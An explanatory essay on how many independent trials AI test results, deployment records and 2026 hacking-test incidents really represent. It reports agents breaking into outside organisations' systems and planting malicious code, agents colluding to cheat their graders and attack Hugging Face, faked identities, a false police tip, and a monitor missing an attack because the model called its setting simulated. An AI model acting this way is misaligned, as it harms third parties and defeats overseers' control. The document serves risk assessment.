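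One follow-up experiment dealt with shared circumstances. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. They focused on cases where no system prompt in the test had made the model more likely than not to choose the harmful option. Their forecasts of that likelihood for the worst prompt in the larger set were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for bell-curve forecasts. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

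These experiments cover growth of up to three orders of magnitude, for instance from 100 queries to 90,000. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion in deployment is growth of six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the straight line holds that far. A larger problem is that the test queries and the deployment queries always came from the same source. The method predicts what happens when people ask many more questions of the same kind, but real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their questions after seeing which ones fail.

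### How much difference does the wording make?

Angell and colleagues tested whether similar queries have similar elicitation probabilities, in which case a safe answer to one would be good evidence about the others. They began with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and five small open-weight models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When each model gave its single most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference that the single answers did not show.

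Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and the researchers warn that such judges make mistakes. Even rare mistakes matter with 10,000 answers per request. A judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag 63% of the requests through these errors alone. The percentages after 10,000 answers are therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

Asking every question thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. If the unsafe version was a hundred times more likely than the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counted as a hundredth of a failure. This gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

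They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model that would answer. The new wordings mostly kept the original meaning, but their elicitation probabilities often differed by several orders of magnitude. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million. When the request was reworded to ask how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimated chance was 19%.

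This was the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, and most of the others made less difference. The one-in-a-million figure is uncertain because 10,000 ordinary samples are far too few to confirm it. The high figures are more reliable. When the researchers gave the models the riskiest wordings directly, harmful answers appeared sooner, and occasional mistakes by the judge could not explain a rate of 19%. Still, these are small models answering single messages, and larger models may respond more consistently to different wordings.

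Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the wordings to accurately predict the riskiest of the remaining 70%. But they divided the wordings at random. Unless they kept all versions of a request together, nearly every request in the second group had versions in the first. The experiment would then show that estimates from some wordings can predict the risk of other wordings of the same requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of new subjects.

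A model's failure rate also depends on where its queries come from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studied two costly but mostly harmless faults, very long answers and endless repetition. It tested ten open-weight models for both, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only. Each model always output its most probable token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. A computer generated the prompts by picking random points in a mathematical space and converting each into a string of tokens from a separate model's vocabulary.

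Because severe cases were rare, Eshra and colleagues approached them in stages. Suppose a program keeps the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, creates variations of them, and again keeps the top tenth. After four rounds, the answers are so long that only one prompt in 10,000 would produce them. This method let the researchers estimate the probability of a severe case from as few as 200 answers, whereas direct sampling, including OpenAI's simulations of deployment, becomes imprecise for rare behaviour.

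The estimates varied substantially depending on which separate model supplied the vocabulary, even when the model under test stayed the same. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The same caution applies to a deployment record, which gives one model's failure rate with one population of users. That rate can change with different users, even if the model's weights stay the same.

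### Many queries in one region

If a model fails on one query in 10,000 on average, the risk might be spread evenly, so that every query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the failure. Or it might be concentrated, so that one query in 10,000 always produces the failure and the others never do. If a tester picks 100 queries at random and asks each once, the chance of seeing a failure is about 1% in either case.

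Now suppose the tester asks each of those 100 queries 1,000 times. If the risk is spread evenly, the tester should see about ten failures and will almost certainly see at least one. If the risk is concentrated, the extra 99,900 answers don't help. The chance of seeing a failure is still 1%, because repeating the queries doesn't change whether the tester picked a dangerous one.

Real models seem to have both kinds of risk. The experiment with 10,000 answers per query suggests that many queries have a small chance of failure, which repetition can reveal. The rewordings show that a slightly different query can have a far higher chance of failure, and no amount of repeating the original would reveal that.

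Deployment records contain a lot of repetition because millions of people ask for help with the same school subjects, programming errors and kinds of email. Their conversations are strong evidence about how the model handles those requests, but weak evidence about how it handles requests that few people make. Many of the most serious failures people worry about would require unusual circumstances, such as an agent with access to a laboratory's equipment.

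Suppose a billion conversations have passed without a particular failure, but only one in ten million involved conditions that could trigger it. The record then contains 100 trials of that failure, and the zero-failure bound is about 3% each time those conditions arise. An analyst who counts all billion conversations gets a bound of three in a billion per conversation. That bound holds as long as people keep using the model in the same way, but it will be far too low if a new product makes those conditions common.

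### When the assessor doubts independence

Salako and Zhao's two papers on failure-free software show how to include a doubt about independence in the calculation. Their method builds on Bayesian inference, in which an assessor begins with a prior and updates it as test results arrive. The assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most b, after n clean tests, is

(chance of a clean record with a failure probability of at most b) / (chance of a clean record overall),

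where both chances are averages over the prior.

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, because that would mean stating how likely every possible failure probability is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

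Salako and Zhao combine this with the model of dependent tests described earlier, in which x is the probability that a test fails and λ the probability that a failure is followed directly by another. The chance q that a success is followed by a failure then follows from x and λ. A failed test comes either after a failure, with probability xλ, or after a success, with probability (1 − x)q. These must add up to x, so

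q = x(1 − λ)/(1 − x).

A clean record of n tests has probability (1 − x)(1 − q)^(n − 1), where 1 − x is the probability that the first test succeeds and 1 − q is the probability that each later test succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. When λ equals 1, the tests are completely dependent, so q is 0 and the probability is 1 − x.

The table shows how doubt affects an assessor who wants a nuclear protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Before testing, the assessor in the left and middle columns is 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and the assessor in the right column is 70% confident that it has no faults. Salako and Zhao use both starting points. The 5% doubt is the suspicion of positive correlation from their earlier nuclear example, placed where it lowers confidence most.

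| Clean tests | 75% confident, no doubt | 75% confident, 5% doubt | 70% confident of no faults, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| 40,000 | 99.1% | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84.7% | 93.3% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9.2% | 93.3% |

In the middle column, confidence rises and then falls, as in the earlier example. Software that fails once in 100,000 independent demands has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 in a row, so after 500,000 passes the assessor has more reason to suspect that all the tests share one outcome.

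In the right column, the software may be perfect, and perfect software passes any number of tests. Confidence therefore doesn't fall, but it stops rising. If θ is the initial confidence that there are no faults and φ the doubt about independence, confidence approaches

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ).

With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the limit is 93.3%; with φ at 1%, it is 98.6%. More tests without failures can't distinguish perfect software from software whose tests all share one outcome. To exceed the limit, the assessor needs another kind of evidence, such as evidence that the tests were varied and that the method of detecting failures works.

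### How a failure can increase confidence

Software with a few failures can therefore warrant more confidence than software with none. Salako and Zhao show this for self-driving cars, where each mile counts as a test and a failure is a fatal event. An assessor wants at most one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. Nobody expects a self-driving car to be perfect, so the assessor assumes the true rate is above zero.

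If the cars have no fatal events, any doubt about independence eventually lowers confidence, as in the middle column of the table. If they have an isolated fatal event followed by many safe miles, confidence can eventually approach certainty. The cars have then produced both outcomes, which shows that not every mile repeats the outcome of the first. The safe miles can therefore count as evidence of a low failure rate.

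A fatal event still lowers confidence at first. After each one, the cars need many more safe miles to reach the same confidence, and they need more after failures on consecutive miles than after isolated failures, because consecutive failures suggest that failures cluster. The advantage over a clean record appears only after a very long period of testing, and only for an assessor who already had some doubt about independence.

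That doubt makes little difference early in testing, when the conservative and ordinary calculations give almost the same confidence. Salako and Zhao found that, among three hypothetical assessors of the nuclear system, the two results stayed close longest for the one who was most confident before testing. The doubt also matters little if the assessor suspects that the tests are negatively correlated, meaning that a failure makes the next test more likely to succeed. This could happen if testers mixed very hard demands with easy ones, but a long clean record is evidence against negative correlation.

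Salako and Zhao's model assumes that each test depends on the one immediately before it. That is a reasonable description of an agent run, in which an early mistake can lead to later ones. But separate conversations have no such order, and a hidden flaw in the weights affects the first conversation of the day as much as the last. The model also assumes that the failure probability stays the same over time, but companies change their system prompts and safeguards while an AI model is in use.

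Deployment would closely resemble the extreme case, in which all tests share one outcome, if a model would cause serious harm only under conditions that have not yet arisen. Every conversation so far would then have passed for the same reason. An assessor who thinks this even slightly probable faces the same limit as in the right column, and another billion ordinary conversations will not raise it.

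### Where conversations are the right unit

For many everyday harms, each conversation can count as a separate trial. Suppose a company wants to know how often its model makes factual errors. It picks 10,000 conversations at random, and experts who check them find errors in 300. The error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.3%. The interval is valid even though all the conversations used the same weights, because the company is asking about this model and its current uses.

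The calculation works because the failure is common enough to observe and different questions trigger different errors. Picking conversations at random also ensures that the sample has the same mix of common and rare subjects as the overall traffic.

The same approach can give a useful bound when no failures are found. If experts check 3,000 random conversations for dangerous medical advice and find none, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. This holds even if the conversations are related, as long as the experts select them independently, check them properly and restrict the conclusion to the traffic they sampled.

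If a company instead took all 10,000 conversations from the day of an election, thousands of people might have asked who won, and a single error about the result would appear thousands of times. The measured error rate would be accurate for that day but a poor estimate for the rest of the year. To estimate the rate over a year, the company would have to treat each day as a group and sample many days.

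## How many trials were there in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems during three sets of tests. The tests measured how well models can hack, and the organisers intended the agents to attack only simulated targets.

The earliest attacks took place in Anthropic's tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes seven runs in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents acting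 against real people in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a real open-source project.

The number of failures in each case depends on the unit:

| Unit | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's test | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | About 5,300 steps in three of the runs | Over 70,000 messages | 19 unsanctioned actions |
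| Agent run | 7 of 481 million transcripts | About 700 of 1,200 agents | 10 of 122 runs |
| Agent-hour | 70 to 240 in the seven runs | Unknown | At least 34 |
| Model version | 4 | Mainly 1 | 2 of 7 |
| Model generation | 2 or 3 | Mainly 1 | 2 |
| Test set-up | 1 partner's environment | 1 | 1 |

Each agent was a single instance, so a count of instances would match the count of runs.

### Seven runs in 481 million transcripts

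Anthropic began searching in July, with about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. That incident was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training exercises and evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

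Seven runs in 481 million is a rate of about 1 in 69 million. Among the 9.2 million transcripts Claude reviewed, the rate is 1 in 1.3 million. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler gives the exact size of the July search as 141,006 runs, six of which involved a break-in, for a rate of 1 in 23,500.

These rates differ so much because the model had no chance to attack an outsider in most of the 481 million transcripts. A model solving a maths problem in training, with no internet connection, can't break into a company's database, so its good behaviour there isn't a trial of whether it would.

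All seven runs took place in tests built by one partner, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* identifies as Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't state which systems were off limits.

In three of the four incidents, the agent had also gotten stuck. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 steps attacking its simulated target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to end the task, but the command didn't work. In the other incident, Claude Mythos 5 followed a clue in its task and published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside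 systems installed it.

Anthropic believes that none of the seven failures would have happened if the partner had sealed off the tests as intended. The open connection was therefore a common cause, so an estimate of how often test environments leak should count one faulty environment.

The four Opus 4.7 runs had even more in common, since they were attempts at the same exercise and all four agents mistook the same real company for the fictional one. Four failures would be alarming if only five runs of that exercise had an open connection, and much less so if 5,000 did.

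### Rare conditions or rare behaviour?

The failure rate per transcript is the product of two numbers:

failures per transcript = (share of transcripts with the right conditions) × (chance of failure under those conditions).

A rate of 1 in 69 million could mean either that the conditions were common and the models almost always behaved well, or that the conditions were very rare and the models often behaved badly in them.

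Anthropic simulated those conditions to estimate the chance of failure under them. An AI auditor gave each model a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. The auditor also simulated the internet and the people on it. Anthropic then counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person.

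In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time. Dividing the seven runs by all the transcripts gives a rate of 1 in 69 million, and the rate for Mythos 5 is about 56 million times that.

If every model involved in the incidents had failed 82% of the time under these conditions, about nine runs would have produced seven failures. At a 31% failure rate, it would have taken about 23 runs. In either case, nearly all of the 481 million transcripts contained no such failure because the conditions never arose.

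A few runs under the right conditions would have been better evidence than all those transcripts. A model that fails 31% of the time has less than a 4% chance of passing nine independent runs in a row, so nine runs without a failure would be enough to reject that rate at 95% confidence.

The simulated rates are probably too high. Anthropic notes that the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which a fixed test would not do. The simulation also counts deception and faked identities as failures, not only break-ins. And whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the simulation, it had expressed the correct belief that something about the situation was fake.

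These problems would have to be very large to change the conclusion about the 481 million transcripts. Even if the true rate for Mythos 5 were a tenth of the measured rate, about 85 runs under the right conditions would account for seven failures.

The 141,006 runs in the July search are a more serious objection. If possible internet access was the only condition that mattered, then all of those runs met it and the models behaved well in all but six, so the behaviour itself would be rare. The dead ends in three of the incidents suggest that other conditions were needed too, and Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that combined mixed signs about whether it was real with no permitted solution. Still, the case for rare conditions would be much stronger if a count showed that few of the 141,006 runs combined an open connection with an impossible task.

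We can also use the simulation to estimate how many independent trials a set of runs is worth. Anthropic tested eight models, and their failure rates ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. If we treat each model's runs as a group, these rates give an intraclass correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, 150 runs of one model provide about as much evidence as five independent trials about how Claude models in general behave in this situation. But this estimate depends heavily on Mythos 5. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.04, and 150 runs are worth about 20 trials.

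### Thousands of steps in one run

The run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software lasted almost 1,900 steps. The model chose what to do at each step, but the steps were not independent trials, because every choice followed from a long history of earlier ones.

Anthropic studied this by replaying the run. Researchers restarted the model from a chosen step, let it continue, and repeated this many times, sometimes after changing the transcript. In one experiment they inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken turns of its own since the reminder, it stopped less often:

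| Model turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The same instruction to the same model was less than half as effective after three turns of the model's own activity.

The history of the run also affected how the model interpreted the results of its actions. When researchers showed these results one at a time to separate instances of Mythos 5, the instances classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described the result as a sign of the real internet for only about 1% of its actions. If the steps had been independent, the two figures should have been similar.

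Replaying one step many times doesn't solve the problem. When Anthropic compared the model's answers after dangerous and harmless steps, it noted that more samples from the same steps would add very little precision, because answers sampled at one step are highly correlated. A thousand replays of one step, like repeats of a single query, provide little information about the other steps, and another run may never reach a similar point.

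As evidence of how often Mythos 5 starts such an attack, the whole run is therefore much closer to one trial than to 1,900. The steps are more useful for estimating how hard it is to stop the model once it has started.

### Stopping by chance

The internal research model broke into a third party's system, but ended its attack after it recognised the name of a real company and declared it out of scope. This looks like good judgement, and it would count in the model's favour in a record of incidents.

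Anthropic replayed the run from that point, allowing up to ten further actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. Its decision to stop in the original run was therefore probably due to chance, and another run with the same weights, instructions and history would usually have continued.

How long the model would have continued the attack depends on whether its later decisions were independent. If each further block of ten actions had a separate 5.5% chance of ending the attack, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If the decisions were completely correlated, so that a model that continued once would always continue, the chance of stopping would remain 5.5% however long the run lasted. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

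The momentum effect suggests the decisions are correlated. But the model's behaviour could also change abruptly. When researchers added an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

A test can also give a clean result by chance. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took no severely harmful action in 18% of runs, although the weights and the kind of task were the same. If Anthropic had run the exercise only once before releasing the model, it would have had a nearly one in five chance of seeing no such action. Runs that share weights and circumstances can therefore have different outcomes, so a test is worth repeating under the right conditions.

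### Was the attack on Hugging Face 700 failures or one?

The agents in Anthropic's incidents worked alone. OpenAI's agents were in contact with each other, which makes their failures harder to count.

OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes for a hacking test called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on any of its tasks within four hours. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat and to trick the software that scored them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

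If the agents were independent trials, 700 out of 1,200 would be a failure rate of 58%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61%. That interval is far too narrow because the agents read the same messages and used each other's discoveries, so one agent's decision to attack made attacking easier and more attractive for others. A second test might have produced no attack, or one that almost every agent joined.

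How often an attack starts is a separate question from how far it spreads, as with the three melted reactors at Fukushima. There is only one trial for estimating how often a large group of agents will start an attack, and it ended in failure. The 700 are evidence of how far an attack spreads after it starts, but together they count as a single measurement.

The 500 or so agents that didn't join are also hard to interpret. Some may have refused, while others may never have read the relevant messages or may have finished their work before the attack began. Only refusals would be evidence that the agents made independent decisions.

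Contact between agents also changes how much we can infer from a clean record. Suppose an agent working alone starts an attack once in 10,000 runs, and when one agent in a group of 1,200 starts an attack, 700 end up taking part. Each test of 1,200 agents then has about an 11% chance of producing an attack, so ten such tests have a 30% chance of all being clean.

An analyst who treats those ten clean tests as 12,000 independent runs will get a zero-failure bound of 1 in 4,000. That bound is correct for how often an agent starts an attack. But the average chance that an agent takes part in one is about 1 in 15, more than 200 times higher, because any attack that occurs will involve hundreds of agents at once.

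The agents also shared weights. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to one model, an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. The 700 agents therefore count as little more than one failure in an estimate of how often OpenAI's training produces a model that will do this.

To test whether other models would behave the same way, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, in which a model could find a message board where other agents had left instructions for attacking Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on flawed exercises that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs.

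This suggests that finding the instructions isn't enough and the model's training matters a lot. But Anthropic's models found old notes, not hundreds of active agents urging them on. The number of runs was also limited, since the margin of error Anthropic gives for the 38% is about what 50 runs would produce. If each production model also had 50 clean runs, the zero-failure bound for each would be about 6%.

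### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI's tests come closest to an ordinary experiment, because AISI knows how many runs it carried out and which models it used. It gave agents a hacking exercise on two simulated networks, with access to the real internet so they could download tools. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
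|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 122 runs, 8% went wrong. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs gives a higher figure, 16%, because some runs contained several actions. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one agent pursuing a single plan. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), that agent worked for 34 hours to get its malicious code accepted. It faked an identity, wrote to the project's maintainer and replaced the code after someone objected, all as part of the same attempt.

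The ten runs weren't fully independent either, and all three sources of dependence between conversations contributed. The agents shared circumstances, since in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct instructions. They also shared weights, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently found the same way to connect their attack tools to the internet. Some agents were also in contact, because one left accounts and instructions in a public place, where later agents found and reused them.

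Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If all the runs were independent and equally likely to include such actions, a gap this large in that direction would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. But if the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions count as only three independent ones, a difference of three to one could easily be chance. The Hacker News also points out that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions.

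A later experiment supports the idea that Mythos 5 was different. In October, Anthropic replayed AISI's most serious run from a particular point, using Mythos 5 and three other models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for the others. The models faced similar conditions this time, but because every replay began at the same point in one run, the results show how differently the models behave there, not how often any of them would reach it.

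AISI's figures also help show whether the behaviour or the conditions were rare in Anthropic's tests. In AISI's tests, the internet was real and no auditor was trying to provoke the models, yet Mythos 5 still acted against outsiders or misused outside services in about one run in five. That is well below the 82% in Anthropic's simulation but thousands of times higher than 1 in 23,500. Hacking tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles.

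Even AISI's denominator could easily grow. iTnews reports that the institute has scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. If someone added 40,000 clean transcripts to the 122 runs, the failure rate would fall from 8% to about 1 in 4,000, although neither the models nor the tests would have changed.

### Failures that nobody noticed

These counts include only the failures that someone found. Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. AISI caught its agents sooner, but only because one of them used an anonymity network, which set off a general security alarm.

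Anthropic also tested one of its automated monitors, an AI system that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It classified the attack as harmless because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The same monitor would probably have missed any other attack in which the agent reasoned this way.

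Claude also did the final review of the 9.2 million transcripts and found all four known incidents. This is encouraging, but finding four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that finds only 47% of such incidents. Incidents unlike the known ones may be harder to find.

Sometimes the transcripts are unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. A count of trials based on those transcripts could be wrong even if the investigators read every word.

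Further incidents have come to light since Anthropic's September assessment. In October, the company disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, so this happened outside any hacking test. The false tip isn't an eighth break-in, but it would add to a count of agents that deceived outsiders.

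Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the work on hacking incidents. The count of seven runs is therefore still based on Anthropic's own search.

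In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and was more confident in this because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's system in January, but nobody discovered this until August. The record of public use that METR cited was still accurate, because the break-in happened in a test, with an unfinished version of the model and without the usual safeguards. But those weeks of public use contained few, if any, trials of what the model would do when given an impossible hacking task and an open connection to the internet.

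## Does a new version, or another company's model, count as a new trial?

The weeks of safe public use that METR cited came from Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026 Anthropic released its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of customers. The new model had different weights and no public record of its own, so Anthropic had to decide how much the records of its earlier models counted in the new model's favour.

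Whether a new version counts as a new trial depends on how similar it is to the old one. If the two are very similar, the old version's clean record is good evidence that the new one is safe. But a clean record for the new version then adds little evidence about the developer's training methods, because a flaw would probably have appeared in both versions or in neither. If the two are very different, the new version is a fresh trial of those methods, but the old record is little help in judging whether the new version is safe.

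Suppose one model in ten comes out of training with a dangerous flaw, and a long record has shown that the old version is sound. Let p be the chance of a flaw, here 10%, and let ρ be the correlation between the two versions. The chance of a sound version followed by a flawed one is p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Dividing this by 1 − p, the chance that the old version is sound, gives the chance that the new version is flawed:

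p(1 − ρ).

By the same formula as for conversations, the two versions together are worth 2/(1 + ρ) independent trials of the developer's methods.

| Correlation between versions (ρ) | Chance that the new version is flawed | Independent trials the two versions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

A developer would like ρ to be high (the bottom row) when deciding whether to release a new version, so that the earlier versions' record applies to it, but low (the top row) when adding up the evidence afterwards, so that each release counts as a separate trial. Someone who counts thirty clean releases as thirty trials, and also argues that each release was safe because it was so much like the last, is assuming two different values of ρ.

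The correlation also differs by type of failure. A new version built on the same base model, with extra training in tool use, may have almost the same gaps in medical knowledge as the old one but behave quite differently as an agent. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 failed far more often than the newer Mythos 5.1, so the older version's failure rate was a poor predictor of the newer one's.

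Small changes also add up. Suppose each version has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it and depends on earlier versions only through that one. The tenth version then has a correlation of only 0.39 with the first. A developer could truthfully describe every release as very similar to the one before, even though the first version's record had lost most of its relevance to the tenth.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

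Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that Mythos Preview would take harmful actions on its own, such as tampering with safety research. It relies partly on the clean record of earlier models. Anthropic believes that its models up to Opus 4.6 were not capable enough to hide harmful goals reliably across very heavy use, so people would have noticed warning signs if one of them had been pursuing such goals. Nobody did, so Anthropic concludes that its process for making models tends to produce models without dangerous goals, at least when they are broadly similar to the earlier ones.

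The conclusion is about the process that produces models, but the evidence comes from only a few of those models. Even if a dozen earlier models were all safe and independent of one another, the zero-failure upper bound on the chance that the process produces a dangerous one would be 22%. The argument therefore depends on the new model resembling the old ones, so that their records are stronger evidence about it than a dozen independent trials would be.

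Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview resembles earlier models less than usual. The jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases, so the company gives the argument less weight than before. Anthropic still gives it some weight because it considers the parts of development that matter most for alignment similar enough. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed some of the passage from the public version to protect its intellectual property.

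Anthropic tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small modifications to its normal training did not readily produce lasting or subtle harmful goals. This suggests a high correlation between versions that differ only slightly. But the research used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic says the result may not carry over to Mythos Preview, because that model is much more capable.

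The argument also assumes that people would have noticed warning signs in earlier models. When Anthropic published its assessment in April, nobody had discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The argument concerns persistent harmful goals, so the break-in doesn't refute it. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. But the company had missed a serious incident in its own transcripts, so an absence of reported warning signs was weaker evidence than it seemed.

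The record of earlier models was one of several sources of evidence, alongside tests of Mythos Preview itself and monitoring of its use inside the company. Overall, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, but higher than for previous models.

### METR's objection

Anthropic had made a similar argument in February about a smaller upgrade, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. It wrote that the two models were so similar in training and capabilities that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals.

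METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputes this. Anthropic gave METR confidential information about how Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed in scale and training. METR also measured both models' abilities, though it called those measurements very uncertain. It judged the changes too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6, and asked for experimental evidence, such as earlier cases in which similar changes had made little difference to a model's alignment.

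METR classified this as a minor issue and mostly agreed that models trained with Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals. But if the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was too large for strong assurance, the objection is stronger for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as a larger step.

METR could raise this objection and still draw confidence from the weeks of public use without contradicting itself, because the public was using the same version of the model that METR was assessing. But such a record exists only after the release, too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

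METR also pointed out that a record can lose relevance when a model's users change, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its assessment would apply to future models. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because a model inside another developer's systems might have more opportunities for sabotage and face weaker safeguards.

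### Software updates in driverless cars

Companies that build driverless cars face the same problem whenever they update a car's software after millions of miles on the road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing the formal argument that such a system is safe, requires the developer to revise the argument after each change and have it approved again. It also notes that several versions may be in operation at once, in which case a company's total mileage combines the records of different systems.

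The procedure doesn't settle how much weight to give the old miles. International safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow "proven in use" arguments, which rest on a long period of successful operation. But *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that these standards don't specify how strongly such a judgement should count after a change, once new evidence arrives. The same problem arises when driving conditions change, since miles driven in autumn and winter may not represent the hazards of spring and summer.

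It proposes a form of conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Salako and Zhao used for software tests. The assessor uses the old record to form a cautious starting belief about the changed system, which reduces the need for new evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

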